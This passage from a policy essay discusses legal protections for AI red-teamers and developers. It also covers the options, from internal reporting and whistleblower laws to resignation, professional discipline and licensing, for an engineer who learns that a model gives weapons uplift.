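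*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that companies may restrict researchers' access to avoid bad headlines and lawsuits, which would harm the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting outsiders from legal claims and account loss if they test in good faith under published rules. They would have to disclose their findings responsibly, not misuse sensitive information, and show afterwards that they had met these conditions. The condition about sensitive information is essential for weapons, because a tester who posts a dangerous answer online has done what the test was meant to prevent. Developers can offer most of this protection by contract without waiting for a law, and doing so would be a small burden.

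Protecting the developers is harder to justify because it takes legal claims away from victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield developers who join an oversight scheme from negligence and other tort claims over what users do with their models. One of its weaker versions would apply only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. This limit is better than the one in Illinois's SB 3444, which does the opposite and protects developers for the worst harms. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving blanket immunity to any company that has a certificate, and the warning applies to both proposals. A company certain of its immunity would have no financial reason to do more than the certificate required.

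*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also describes a version with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victims prove otherwise. This seems the best option if the developer has to earn the presumption by testing properly, showing the full results to an independent body and acting on them. The team that found uplift and added good safeguards would qualify, as would a team that couldn't rule out uplift and added them, but the manager who cancelled the test would not.

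American evidence law already contains a similar compromise. If a company repairs a machine after an accident, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might leave dangerous machines unrepaired. A legislature could take roughly the same approach to test reports while still allowing them in court. The families could use the report to show that the safeguards were too weak for the danger it described, but not to claim punitive damages merely because the company had looked for the danger and found it.

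## Refusing, reporting and being held to account

Safe harbours would mostly help companies and outside researchers. Our engineer works inside a company, and once she has read the testers' report she has to decide what to do. She can write down her concern, ask for another test, tell somebody more senior, refuse the work, go to a regulator, resign or speak in public. She usually has to give up more to take the later steps, and some of them could also spread the information that worries her.

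### Steps inside the company

Keeping a dated note of what she heard and whom she told takes almost no effort. It may protect her later, since a panel investigating an attack would otherwise depend on people's memories. It can also count against her if she carries on with the same work, because it proves what she knew. The note should leave out technical content, including the model's answers. "Novices did better on one task with the model" is enough. Taking test results home would put dangerous material on an unsecured laptop and probably break her confidentiality agreement.

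Asking for a test is also fairly safe, because comparing the model with and without her data is an ordinary technical request, though it may annoy a manager with a launch date to meet. If the company has already run the test and won't show her the results, she can ask whether the people who have seen them know what she added to the training data.

If that fails, she can report the matter internally. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to do this. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that a company could probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people may use the channel,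 and that the law doesn't expressly forbid it to try. Because directors and perhaps lawyers will read her report, she should say where the results are stored instead of pasting them in.

Refusing the task spreads no information, but the law gives her little protection if her employer fires her for it. California protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but adding biology data to a model is legal. She would do better to ask for different work first.

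### Going to a regulator

| | California SB 53 and the state's general law | EU whistleblower rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Cover the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Still a bill in November 2026 |
| Who has protection | "Covered employees" who report dangers; all employees who report lawbreaking | Employees, contractors and suppliers, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
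| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of law | A violation of the AI Act | A violation of federal law; a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate; for lawbreaking, any government agency | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act |

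In California, whether an engineer is a covered employee depends on whether they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester who wrote the report almost certainly qualifies, but someone who prepares training data may not. LawAI thinks the phrase could cover much of a company's staff or only a few safety specialists, and that a court may have to decide.

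If she isn't covered, she is protected only when she has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. Uplift by itself isn't illegal, but a misleading public statement about it may be, and so may a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework. Before she contacts the Attorney General, she should compare the test report with what the company has published. If the company promised a trial with novices in its framework and didn't run one, she has a violation to report, whatever her job title, though reporting it warns the state about the weapon risk only indirectly.

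The problem for covered employees is that they must judge how bad the danger is. The law protects their warning only if they reasonably believe that the danger reaches its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI fears that people will keep quiet because they can't do that calculation. New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person, so an engineer with the same evidence would have better protection there than in California.

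SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. A California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes how the law leaves out many other roles and circumstances. Excluding contractors seems the worst gap for weapons risks, because AI companies often hire them for red-teaming. A contractor who has gotten dangerous help from a model may have no protection when she reports it.

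An employer will rarely admit that it dismissed someone for speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employee. An employee has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large",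 so a company has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

Giving dangerous information to a regulator is much safer than giving it to a newspaper. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, and officials who pass them on must "strongly consider" the risks to public safety and national security. If a report might contain nuclear secrets, an employee should find an official with the right clearance before sending any details.

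But the regulator may do nothing. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. In September 2026 senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable care and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

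The European rules are better suited to uplift. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general models, so a company that ignores evidence of uplift may be breaking the law, and an employee can report it without having to find a false statement. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to the company report anonymously in any EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and within three months, or six in exceptional cases, reports on what it has done.

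The tool opened before legal protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblowing Directive started to cover violations of the AI Act. Some member states may be slow to implement this, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. The protection comes through member states' national law, so it probably wouldn't stop an American company from dismissing an engineer in San Francisco who had used the tool.

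The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would help her most. She would need only a reasonable belief that her company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. She would have to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal jury if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days.

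Congress hasn't passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in its favour. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also still being negotiated when Defense Daily published *Kaine*, and it isn't clear whether the amendment will survive. Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that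 hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another federal bill could weaken California's protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that the House's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Without those duties, an employee outside the safety team would have few violations left to report. According to a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, state laws that are more protective would stand, so the effect depends on the final wording.

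### Resigning and speaking in public

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

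SB 53 now forbids developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. However, it doesn't mention former employees, whom the federal bill would expressly protect. It also doesn't cover statements to the press, so a developer may still be able to enforce a promise of silence against someone who gives an interview.

Resigning can attract attention that a memo wouldn't. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters reported that alarm about AI grew afterwards. His warning was about AI in general, so he didn't need a confidential test result to support it. An engineer who resigns over uplift in one particular model has a harder choice, because her most persuasive evidence may also be the most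 dangerous to disclose. She also loses access to later results, so her knowledge will soon be out of date.

The law protects her least if she goes public. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, and the federal bill doesn't list journalists among the people she could tell. The EU directive does protect public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or when she has good reason to think the danger is imminent.

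She can still limit the harm. Developers already announce that their models have reached a biological or chemical threshold, so she adds little danger by saying that her company reached one and concealed it. Naming the task on which the model helped most, or the safeguard that fails, would add a good deal more, because someone seeking a weapon would then know which model to try and how. If the company denies everything, she should offer her proof to a government institute rather than publish it, and accept that some readers won't believe her in the meantime.

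### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

An employee who plans to refuse or resign will probably hear from a colleague that the company will just hire someone else. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this argument in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can have a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who looks only at consequences will tell George to take the job. Williams thought such a person reaches this answer too easily, by treating George's deepest convictions as one more item to weigh.

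The argument about consequences can be put into numbers. Let *q* be the probability that the company finds a replacement, and let the replacement's work be *c* times as dangerous as the engineer's. If the company drops the work when it can't replace her, her refusal reduces the expected harm when:

q × c < 1

If *q* is 80%, the replacement's work would have to be more than 25% more dangerous than hers for her refusal to make things worse. If *q* is 99%, a difference of just over 1% is enough. A company with thousands of applicants can replace most people, so a careful engineer may well do more good by staying. But if she is one of the few people who can turn laboratory experience into training data, *q* could be much lower, and finding a replacement would still take time.

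People who use the argument seldom estimate *q* and instead assume that it is 100%. They also consider each person's choice separately. If ten engineers each go along because the other nine would, all ten do the work, although they might have stopped it by refusing together.

The argument also doesn't settle whether she would be responsible for what she did. A getaway driver can't defend himself by proving that the gang knew other drivers. Dennis Thompson objects that an excuse available to every possible replacement leaves nobody responsible, and his objection applies here too. I think these replies defeat the argument as an excuse, but it still gives her some reason to stay.

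The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced the same choice during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He joined the work at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first, and he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, so he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of being a spy. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and left on Christmas Eve.

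After Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the other scientists finished the bomb, and the United States used two against Japan in August 1945. His departure had no effect on the project, but he left in silence, so it could hardly have persuaded anyone else to leave. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that the reason scientists most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

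Leo Szilard stayed on the project, but that didn't stop the bomb either. In July 1945 he organised a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. President Truman apparently never saw the petition. Rotblat went into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. He might have done all that even if he had stayed until the end of the war, though leaving early probably made people readier to listen to him.

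The engineer's position is less clear-cut, because she is working on a model for drug discovery, while Rotblat knew he was building a bomb. She can still decide the way he did. His reason for taking part depended on a factual belief, and he left when that belief turned out to be false. If her reason is that the safeguards work, she can decide now which test result would change her mind. Otherwise she could use "I can do more good from the inside" to justify staying whatever the company did.

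### What a professional society can do

Someone who thinks the reckless product lead broke the ACM code by releasing a model whose safeguards he knew didn't work can complain to the society. Principle 4.2 treats violations as inconsistent with membership and asks members who recognise a breach to consider reporting it. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics handles complaints under a separate enforcement policy, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion. AAAI kept the same principle when it adapted the code, and its heaviest penalty is also expulsion.

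Expulsion would embarrass the product lead, but he could keep working, because nobody needs to belong to either society to build AI. If he had never joined, neither society could expel him. The societies can bar people from their own conferences, but other organisations run NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most important conferences in machine learning.

A society would also struggle to establish the facts. It can't force a company to hand over test results, and a member who attached them to a complaint might break her confidentiality agreement and spread dangerous information to the panel. Without the results, the panel could hardly decide whether the model gave material uplift.

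No professional body is known to have disciplined an AI practitioner over weapons risk. These bodies often handle complaints confidentially, so one may have issued a private warning, but an expulsion would probably have made the news.

### Licences that a board can take away

Licensed engineers have more to lose. In July 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A design change had doubled the load on some connections, and the engineers had approved it without checking the calculations. Prosecutors brought no charges, but Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, and a state appeals court upheld its findings of gross negligence in 1988. The court took gross negligence to mean conscious indifference to a professional duty, so the board didn't have to prove that either man knew the walkways would fall.

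Medical boards can also end careers, and one has judged a doctor's work on weapons. Wouter Basson, a South African cardiologist, ran the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme. A criminal court acquitted him in 2002. In 2013 a committee of the Health Professions Council of South Africa found him guilty of unprofessional conduct, rejecting his argument that he had acted as a soldier, not a doctor. A court later set the proceedings aside over concerns about bias on the committee. The case supports the idea that a profession can apply its own standard after an acquittal, but it also shows how long a determined defendant can resist being disciplined.

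A licence for AI engineers would weaken the argument that someone else will do the work. If every qualified replacement also risked losing their licence, the company would find it harder to replace an engineer who refused, and *q* would fall. Her manager would also have to take her refusal more seriously.

Under the existing model, however, most American states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer that employs them, and most engineers in the country work without a licence. A law for AI that copied this exemption would leave out nearly everyone at the big developers. A board would also need an accepted standard of competent work, which the field doesn't yet have for measuring uplift. And developers could still move the work to a country that doesn't require licences.

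A state could start with a much smaller group. Gillum lost his licence partly because his seal was on the drawings, which made him answerable for other people's work. A legislature could require a licensed person to sign the biological and chemical assessment of each new frontier model before release. The signer would need access to the training data and test results, and could lose their livelihood for signing without reading them.
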